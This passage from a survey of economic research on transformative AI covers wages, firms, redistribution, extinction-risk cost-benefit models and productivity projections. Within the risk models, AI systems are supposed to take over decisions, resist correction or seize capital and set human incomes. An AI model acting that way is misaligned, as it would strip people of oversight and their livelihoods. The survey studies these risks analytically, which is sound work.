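| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
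| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, while wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level. These outcomes differ from business as usual because both scenarios assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh defend this assumption by arguing that the brain's computing power is finite. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether AI will reach the limit in five years or fifty.

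Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and human work permanently stops being scarce after 25 years. If machines also automate research, technology improves so quickly that wages recover from the collapse and soar. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to operate but do not model them together, so their paper does not establish whether wages rise or fall in the long run.

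Society could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. A government that wanted the highest possible wages would let automation run freely for 14 years of the baseline AGI scenario and then hold it back. Wages would keep growing exponentially. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would forgo almost everything it could have produced.

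### The cost of computing as a ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for the NBER volume on transformative AI, Restrepo (2025) starts from the point where people know how to do every job with computers and asks whether using them for a given job is worth the computing power.

Suppose that a computer can do an hour of an accountant's work with 1,000 units of computing, and that a unit costs 5 cents. The machine's hour costs $50. An accountant who asks for $60 loses the work. If accountants ask for $40, firms prefer them to machines and compete for them until the wage is close to $50. The wage in a job that machines and people both do is

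wage = price of a unit of computing × units needed to do the job.

If the accountant could also do a job that takes a machine 3,000 units of computing, the wage would be $150. In Restrepo's model, people therefore move to whichever job they can do that saves the most computing, and the ceiling on their pay depends on how much computing a machine would need to do that job.

Restrepo argues that complete specialisation between people and machines would not last. This answers the common objection that trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, so people could specialise in what they do relatively well and leave the rest to machines. As computing power grew, machines would produce more but people would not, so whatever people made would become scarce. Machines would then start doing that work too, and their cost would set its price.

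This applies to what Restrepo calls bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing. Energy, logistics and science are likely examples. "Supplementary" work, perhaps including crafts, hospitality and live performance, can stay the same size while everything else grows. Machines may never take it over, but it won't necessarily pay well. People keep these jobs because enough of them are willing to work for less than the cost of the computing that would replace them. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated. In the chapter, Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work, and the ceiling on wages applies whether or not that work is automated.

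Total income, meanwhile, grows with the stock of computing power, so the labour share falls towards zero. This could take a long time. Restrepo estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the computers in the economy perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^26 to 10^28, so people still account for nearly all the computing on this measure. Trammell and Korinek's estimate of how many virtual researchers the world's chips could run suggests the fall could happen sooner. If that number kept growing at its recent rate, it would match the human population in about eight years. Labour could then earn at most half of all income, provided that software was as capable and efficient as the brain.

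How wages reach the ceiling depends on whether computing power or software holds back automation. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks one at a time as automating each becomes worthwhile, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the software is missing, a breakthrough can suddenly automate a profession's last remaining task, and its wage falls abruptly. Workers whose jobs can't yet be automated earn large premiums.

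### Whether workers as a whole would lose

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose an economy had 1,000 workers who each produced 100 units before AGI. Afterwards, ten of them with a representative mix of skills could move to a zone without AGI and produce 1,000 units by the old methods. The rest of the economy would lose what those ten had contributed, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If their wages added up to only 800, the move would raise total output by 200. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so this gain is impossible and their wages must add up to at least 1,000.

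The argument is clever, but its conclusion is about workers' total income, so accountants might still lose half their income while care workers gained more than the accountants lost. It also holds only if ten people are as productive per head as a thousand, and if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs.

In Restrepo's model, cheaper computing does not reduce what the accountant's wage can buy, because the same progress makes everything else cheaper too. If the price of computing halves every two years, the ceiling on that wage falls from $50 an hour to $1.56 after ten years and 5 cents after twenty, which would be below subsistence anywhere if other prices stayed the same. But suppose better software lets machines do every task with a tenth of the computing. An hour of accounting is then worth a tenth as many units of computing, but each unit produces ten times as much, so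 the wage buys exactly what it did before.

The objection holds if people need something that machines can't make more of. If food requires land, and data centres or solar farms can outbid farmers for it, food does not become cheaper along with computing, and 5 cents an hour is starvation pay. The zone without AGI would not help, since it would have to pay the same price for land. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in this case. He replies that AGI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still be higher than before. This is a fair reply for humanity as a whole, but it offers little to people who own no land. Wages also decline permanently in Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, so the worry does not depend on unusual assumptions.

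The chapter's discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Their best point is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, whereas today's jobs are already partly automated. Going from partial to full automation could lower wages even if going from no automation to full automation raises them. In Korinek and Suh's table, for example, the wage is the same at 0% and 100% automation but falls by nearly four-fifths between 70% and 100%.

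Thompson and colleagues also doubt that people would still be paid what they contribute if the owners of AI systems became rich enough to dominate politics. They question whether machines can replace every kind of work at any price, giving the example of sport, where spectators want to see people struggle. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Trammell and Alex Imas, co-author with Koh and Legg of *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), discussed an economy built on such tastes. People would pay one another for human services but also spend part of their income on machine-made goods. That money would not return to the human economy, because machines would not buy human services. This suggests that human services could keep people employed while their share of the economy shrank.

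The discussants' other doubts concern timing. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, and they would like economists to model who pays for it. The quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–13. They also cite a 2024 study of computer vision in which people remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. But those price figures are old, and the discussants' own data on language models show that algorithms improved between 2014 and 2023 by the equivalent of a 22,000-fold increase in computing. Slow progress would also only delay the effects on workers, because the ceiling would still be in place.

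### When physical work stays scarce

Korinek and Suh treat all tasks alike, but Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, separate intelligence work, which people can do remotely, from physical work, such as surgery and classroom teaching, which has to happen in a particular place. AI can take over all the intelligence work, but the two kinds are hard to substitute for each other, so extra intelligence eventually achieves very little. Kording, a neuroscientist, gave Penn Today the example of restacking books on a table, which a cleverer person might do faster, but only up to the speed their hands can move.

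Wages in this model rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence tasks. Automation makes physical workers more valuable, because there is more intelligence output to combine with their work. It also pushes other people into physical jobs, where they compete for a fixed stock of buildings and machines, and this crowding eventually outweighs the gain. Solving the model with the paper's baseline values shows wages peaking when about 30% of intelligence tasks are automated, at a third above their level with no automation. Wages are less than 2% below the peak at 50% automation and about a fifth below it at full automation, which is still slightly above where they started.

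Kording and Marinescu estimate very roughly that computers had taken over 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018. If that is right, the economy is close to the top of the curve and most of the gain has already happened.

However, the location of the peak deserves little confidence. Kording and Marinescu write that two of their values, the weight of the physical sector in output and the weight of capital within that sector, were "set to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". When they raise the first from 0.2 to 0.35, the hump disappears and wages rise all the way to full automation. The elasticity between physical and intelligence work matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. They borrow 0.6 from estimates for capital and labour in American factories. With a value of 0.9, wages are far lower at full automation than with no automation.

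The baseline also holds the stock of AI constant while automation advances. If AI capital doubles every six months and automation takes five years, wages rise quickly and then level off without falling. If AI capital doubles every two years and physical and intelligence work are easy to substitute for each other, wages dip during automation and then grow without limit, and the easy substitution contributes to both the dip and the later growth.

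With the model's baseline elasticities, automation can lower wages only if it moves people into physical jobs, a prediction that can be tested now. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues whose estimates imply that the employment share of food preparation and serving, a physical occupation, has been falling because firms that don't use AI grow more slowly. If this is typical of physical work, AI should so far have raised wages. The model's conclusions would change if robots became cheap, because displaced workers could no longer count on finding physical jobs. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, which Kording and Marinescu consider slow by the standards of software.

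### Firms and the work of checking

The wage models contain hardly any firms, only an efficient economy that assigns each task to whoever does it most cheaply. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) start from a problem missing from that economy, which is that someone has to check whether the machine did the job properly. In their model, the cost of doing a task falls with the price of computing, but the cost of checking it falls much more slowly because checking takes human time and experience. Checking therefore becomes the bottleneck, as testing was in the medicine economy. If an AI agent drafts a thousand contracts a day and a lawyer can review ten, the firm has ten contracts it can rely on.

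Wages for any work whose quality a firm can measure fall towards the cost of computing, as in Restrepo's model, even if the work is prestigious or requires long training. People who can verify results, or who accept liability for them, earn more because their work is the bottleneck. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to reorganise as a "sandwich", in which people decide what to do, machines do it and people check the results. Firms could also be much smaller, because one person can direct so many machines.

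The arrangement undermines itself in two ways. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates junior jobs stops training the people who would later do the checking. Senior staff record what they know in data that firms can use to train their replacements. A firm under competitive pressure may then find it profitable to skip the checking, because it keeps the savings while others bear much of the damage.

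This whole argument depends on AI being unreliable at checking AI's work. Catalini and colleagues argue that models share blind spots, so one model approves another's mistakes. If machines became reliable checkers, verification would be another task with a computing cost, and the premium for human verification would disappear. It largely has for mathematical proofs, where software can confirm each step.

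In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) cites payroll data showing that early-career employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, but describes the evidence overall as mixed. The sandwich model predicts this decline, but ordinary automation of simple tasks would produce the same pattern, so the data do not yet favour one theory. How firms made up largely of AI agents would deal with one another is a more open question. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) mostly list questions for economists, including what institutions markets would need if agents planned and traded with little human oversight.

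### Redistribution when capital earns nearly everything

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares proposals for supporting people if wages no longer do, using a simplified version of Growiec's hardware-software model. In this model, once AI can do all the essential thinking, physical capital, including chips and robots, becomes the bottleneck, and its owners eventually receive almost all income. The income shares of human workers and AI software both fall towards zero.

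That last result determines which taxes would work. A "token tax", a charge on the use of AI models, could reduce inequality considerably at first, because ownership of AI companies is so concentrated. In the long run it would raise almost no revenue, whereas a tax on capital, including chips and robots, would keep its tax base.

If one person receives 100 from capital and another receives nothing, a 40% tax on capital income raises 40, and a universal basic income pays each of them 20, leaving them with 80 and 20. Universal basic capital can produce the same incomes by putting 40% of the shares in a fund that both own equally. Growiec and colleagues prefer basic capital in some respects. Its payments grow automatically with the capital stock, while a basic income needs a rule that links it to capital income, and capital owners would lobby against that rule. The researchers also think owners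 would have more opportunity to hide or move assets under a tax. Basic capital's weakness is that people must not be able to sell their shares. If they could, the poorest would probably sell first, and ownership would become concentrated again.

The framework leaves out how saving and investment respond to taxes, so it can be used to rank policies by their effect on inequality but not to determine how high a tax should be. Its central assumption is that hardware, not software, remains scarce and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. This is in some tension with the paper's observation that a handful of companies dominate frontier AI. If those companies could keep charging monopoly prices, software would continue to earn a large share, and the token tax would remain useful.

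National governments face a further difficulty because they can distribute income from capital only if they can reach that capital, and many countries own few chips and no leading AI company. Growiec and colleagues point out that the missing income has the same effect on inequality among a country's residents whether it goes to foreigners or to AI systems that own property. They take the second possibility seriously. As long as such systems respected human property, people would keep a separate economy that shrank relative to the AI systems' economy. If the systems seized the capital, they would set human incomes, "potentially at zero", and taxes or funds would have no effect.

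## Economic models of extinction risk from AI

Most of the growth and wage models above assume that people will survive to receive an income. A few economists have also modelled the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. As economists do when evaluating dams and vaccines, they estimate how well off people would be under each choice, weight each outcome by its probability, and pick the choice with the highest expected total. They count wellbeing as zero from the date of extinction onwards. Economists call the imaginary decision-maker who makes this calculation on everybody's behalf a "social planner".

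### Growth against survival

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, has the simplest model. In it, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Once the society switches the AI off, people keep their higher consumption forever and the extinction risk ends.

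The right number of years depends on what a year of life is worth. Americans' lives have a conventional value of about $10 million each. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times annual consumption per person. The first year of AI therefore costs a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which comes to 6% of a year's consumption. It gains 10%, so the society should start. It should continue as long as

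yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate.

As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and staying alive is worth more dollars. At a yearly risk of 1%, the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. With log utility, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the results are:

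| | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life, in years' consumption | 6 + ln *c* | 7*c* − 1 |
| Consumption when that value reaches 10 | 55 times today's | 1.57 times today's |
| Years of running the AI | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total chance of extinction | 33% | 4% |

Log utility justifies a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in living standards, whereas the other function justifies only a 4% chance. If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year's loss (12%) exceeds its gain (10%), so the society should never start under either function. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how sensitive the answer is.

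The same formula implies that people with higher incomes should accept less risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years' consumption and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 years' consumption and should refuse even a 1% risk.

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and assumes the economy grows by 2% a year if society does not adopt it. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

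| What AI delivers if people survive | Near-log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the mortality rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, because utility has an upper limit. Utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway, and at the paper's discount rate it provides half the gain, which reduces the justified risk to one in fourteen.

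This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and Jones points out that such gains are "in the same units" as extinction risk. The effect is stronger if the planner cares more about future generations, because they would live longer too. A planner who barely discounts the future would accept an extinction risk of about 90% for an AI that brings infinite consumption and halves mortality, even with a risk aversion of 3.

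This last result is hard to accept, and it depends partly on two assumptions. The first is that mortality never improves without AI, which rules out slower medical progress. The second is that the planner regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would find the risk of extinction much worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

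### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much reducing the risk is worth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

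The answer also depends on what the money can achieve. The baseline inputs are:

| Input | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without any spending | 1%, once, after ten years |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | Half |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | Half |
| Value of a person's remaining life | 180 years' consumption ($10 million) |
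| Risk aversion | 2 |
| Value of future generations | None |

With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives optimal spending between 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and 29.5%, if the planner also values a future population as large as today's. Jones then draws the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is at least 1% in about 65% of them and zero in a third.

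The inputs for how effective safety research is are as speculative as those for the risk. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of this research reduces extinction risk. The draws in which no spending is justified combine a low risk with research that does little to reduce it.

### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Jones treats extinction as a single event. *The Economics of p(doom)*, which Growiec wrote with Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business, divides the path to it into four steps, each with its own probability. Transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), takes over the important decisions (*p*₂), and has goals that conflict with human flourishing (*p*₃). If its goals are good at first, they may still go wrong later, and the AI may resist correction (*p*₄). The probability of doom is then

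*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

If each step has a probability of one half, the total is 19%. "Doom" here includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow it down. The planner in their model therefore chooses between a takeover and slower growth under human control. In the baseline, a takeover raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. With these values, the planner would accept a takeover only if the immediate risk of extinction were at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner would accept a takeover only if humanity had at least 196 years left. If the danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never accept a takeover.

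These tolerances are far lower than Jones's, and much of the difference comes from an assumption about the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum at which life is worth living. Their results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people today have 99.5% of the highest utility they could reach, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with Jones's six. Changing only this value to Jones's raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that a planner would refuse AI unless it were almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on how they scale consumption.

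They also calculate that the planner, with log utility, would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, that sacrifice would put people only about seven years behind where they would have been. This estimate is also much less sensitive to the value of life, and using Jones's figure for that value would lower it only to about 80%.

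Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but their calculation supports a weaker claim because it values a guarantee of safety in a very rich future economy without accounting for whether anyone could provide one. Jones's calculation is more useful for setting a budget because it includes how effective the spending is, even though his figure for effectiveness is a guess.

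*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging extinction risk can weaken the incentive to prevent it, because people who may not be alive later have less reason to invest in the future.

### Adopting a dangerous technology gradually

A society unsure whether a technology is dangerous can also adopt it slowly and see what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Their examples of disasters include disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. They measure the damage in lost output, so the model covers serious harm rather than extinction as such.

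In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20%. If one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. The damage in each affected sector is one to five times its output, and half the sectors can't switch back. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

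In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more promising technology should spread more slowly, partly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, a more promising technology should spread faster. The model's planner is risk-neutral, so the case for caution rests on adoption being hard to reverse, whereas Jones's results are driven by the diminishing value of consumption.

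Acemoglu and Lensman's model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example. It doesn't cover growth of 10% or 30%, so the 40 to 60 years is not a timetable for transformative AI. In the model, society also learns about dangers at the same speed however little it uses the technology. If people discover dangers mainly through use, they learn less by waiting, and Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that experiments in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. Slower growth could even be more dangerous. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth may shorten a "time of perils" in which humanity is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety.

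Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, since a social media company can profit from disinformation that harms everyone else. A sector-specific tax on use would correct both problems but requires detailed knowledge of the possible harms. A cruder alternative is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar effect when two AI developers race to deploy AGI. Unlike a planner, each developer ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other.

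### Whether guessed probabilities can support a conclusion

All these calculations need a probability that nobody knows how to measure. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but nobody has built a superintelligence before. The estimates that Growiec and Prettner collect range from under 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95%, for the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures are speculation presented as measurement. The objection applies especially to economists, because their formulas can turn a guess into a result with three significant figures. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises Jones's papers for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people at all.

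Policy may not require a precise estimate of the risk. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future. Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude that even low probabilities justify substantial investment. A government that declines to estimate the probability and spends nothing is still acting as though the risk were negligible or impossible to reduce.

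Jones's spending model allows a direct test of the claim about small probabilities. The table varies the chance of extinction and keeps the other inputs at their baseline values. The last column also assumes that spending is much less effective, so that only a fifth of the risk can be removed and spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of that part.

| Chance of extinction over the decade | Best spending, baseline | Best spending, less effective |
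|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.6% of GDP | 22.3% of GDP |
| 2% | 23.2% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 0.3% | 2.7% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

In the baseline, the reply holds over a wide range of risk estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.5% and someone who thinks it is 5% should both want to spend at least 8% of GDP. But the reply fails if the risk is below about 0.24%. The first dollar of spending buys survival worth about $4.20 at a risk of 1%, but only 42 cents at 0.1%, where the best budget is therefore zero. With the less effective spending, the cut-off rises to about 1.8%.

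Some forecasts fall below these cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner list an estimate of 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction. Such figures typically cover the whole century. Spread evenly over 75 years, 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, which justifies no spending in either column. Valuing a future population as large as today's, as in Jones's 29.5% case, lowers the baseline cut-off to about 0.06%, still slightly above the forecast.

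*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that its planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even with probabilities that the paper links to LeCun, but those probabilities assume that AI has already taken over. They are a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of later extinction. LeCun's overall figure is under 0.01%, which the paper matches by assuming, purely as an illustration, only a 0.5% chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over. At a 0.01% chance of immediate extinction, the same formula gives about 0.2% of consumption, assuming that the money could buy complete safety. For the United States alone, that would be nearly $40 billion a year, far more than the roughly $50 million that the paper cites for worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

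## Numerical projections of AI's effect on output

Most models in the earlier sections describe what would happen if machines could do nearly everything, and few give a date. Other economists have tried to estimate how much AI will add to output within the next five or ten years. In the best-known low projection, AI raises productivity by less than 1% in total over a decade. In the most extreme of a set of scenarios from September 2026, US output grows by 15% in a single year before 2030. The two results come from very similar formulas and differ mainly in their assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how quickly people adopt it.

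### Acemoglu's multiplication

The low projection comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, released as an NBER working paper in May 2024 and published in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025. It uses Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result about how savings in one activity affect the whole economy. If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, economy-wide productivity rises by about 5% × 10% = 0.5%. Applying the theorem to AI requires knowing how much of the economy's work AI affects and how much AI saves on that work.

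Acemoglu took the numbers from existing studies. One study estimated that tasks worth 19.9% of GDP are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or considerably speed them up. Another found that using AI would pay for itself in only 23% of the exposed tasks. Two studies of writing and customer service suggested that AI saves 27% of labour costs on average, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the affected work. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out the calculation as

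19.9% × 23% × 27% × 57% = 0.70%.

The published version gives an increase in TFP of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. This corresponds to a total saving of 14.4% on each affected task instead of 15.4%. Acemoglu considers even 0.66% too high, because the early studies measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to 0.53%. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, AI would have to add two percentage points a year to meet the research agenda's threshold, about thirty times what Acemoglu projects.

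Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, two French economists, put different numbers into the same formula and get a result ten times as large. They take their exposure figure from a study based on the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. They assume the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, which makes AI worth using in half of the exposed tasks by the end of the decade. They also include a study of programmers that Acemoglu left out, which raises the average saving to 40%. The last column of the table shows Acemoglu's result with only one input changed.

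| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% (no change) |
| All inputs together | 0.7% | 6.8% | |

In proportional terms, exposure accounts for about half of the tenfold difference, the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective for a third, and the cost saving for the rest. Researchers also disagree most about exposure. The estimates that Aghion and Bunel collect run from 18.5% to 68%, largely because the studies define exposure differently. The 23% figure is weak for another reason: it comes from a study of computer vision, but both projections apply it to language models.

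The inputs are multiplied together, so moderately more optimistic values for each produce a much higher total. Aghion and Bunel estimate 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, with a central estimate of 0.68, which puts Acemoglu's result at the bottom of their range. In *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) add trade between industries and likely future adoption rates, and get 0.25 to 0.6 points.

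Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when electricity spread in the 1920s, and US growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% with computers and the internet in the late 1990s. If AI had a similar effect, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth until everyone had adopted it. This is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but it assumes AI is about as important as electricity or the internet, which is what economists disagree about.

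Even with better inputs, the formula would be unreliable for large effects. If all tasks were exposed to AI, using it were profitable in every one, and it saved 100% of labour costs, AI would do all human work for free. The formula would then give a TFP gain of 57% over ten years, or less than six points a year, whereas the growth models described earlier predict explosive growth in the same situation. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so the formula suits a technology with modest effects but can't be used to show that AI's effects will be modest.

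### A slow start and a fast finish

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from seventy years of automation in the United States, whereas Acemoglu starts from studies of recent AI systems. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth came mainly from automating more tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

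They then simulate two futures in which automation also speeds up research. In the first, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 percentage points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

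The slow start in both simulations comes from weak links. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. To show how much this matters, they suppose that cognitive work worth a third of GDP became infinitely productive overnight. GDP would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3, rise by half with 0.5, and more than triple with 0.75. If only software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 2% or less at any elasticity up to 0.5.

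The historical estimates are less certain than their precision implies. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The faster simulation also starts with 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the rate the United States has had, so its dates are probably too early even if its mechanism is right.

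The paper's projections have also changed between versions. In the February 2026 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), output was 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. The March version, marked preliminary, lowered the 2060 figure to 13%. In the faster simulation, the March version had growth of nearly 10% for 2040, but Jones showed 13% in a talk in May.

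Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones and Tonetti, accepts their model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots would remove the human weak links. The blogger expects such robots around 2030, while the slower simulation implies they arrive in the 2040s or later. The blogger correctly identifies this timing as the assumption that matters, but has little evidence for the earlier date. The evidence is mainly that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown rapidly. The research organisation METR has measured this trend largely for software, and the blogger simply asserts that it will extend to physical work.

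### Making AI progress part of the model

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve as ideas accumulate, but AI chips and training runs are not represented. The research group Epoch AI built its model around these, and Erdil and colleagues describe it in *GATE* (2025). GATE joins a model of AI development to a model of economic growth. It is called an "integrated assessment" model, a term from climate economics for models that combine the climate and the economy. In the model, investment buys more computing power, which together with better algorithms allows AI to do more tasks. This automation raises output, which pays for more investment.

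GATE is an interactive tool whose results depend on what the user enters, so it has no single forecast to compare with Acemoglu's. Its great advantage is that it explains why AI's abilities rise. However, the user has to enter how much computing power it would take to automate all work, which nobody knows. If the user's figure is a thousand times too low, GATE projects full automation much too early.

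### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* by letting users set the assumptions about AI progress. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, and released it in September 2026 with an online tool that lets anyone change the assumptions. The paper covers the United States up to the start of 2030.

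Their model divides workers into two groups. About 62% work in cognitive occupations, such as management, law, sales and office work, and AI affects only them. The user chooses how many of the economy's tasks AI can do, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it saves each time. Multiplying these three numbers together and by labour's 60% share of income gives the rise in TFP. This is almost exactly Acemoglu's calculation. Unlike that calculation, the model also has investors build more capital in response to higher returns, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in occupations they may not know.

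The upper half of the table gives the main assumptions for 2030 and the lower half gives the results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
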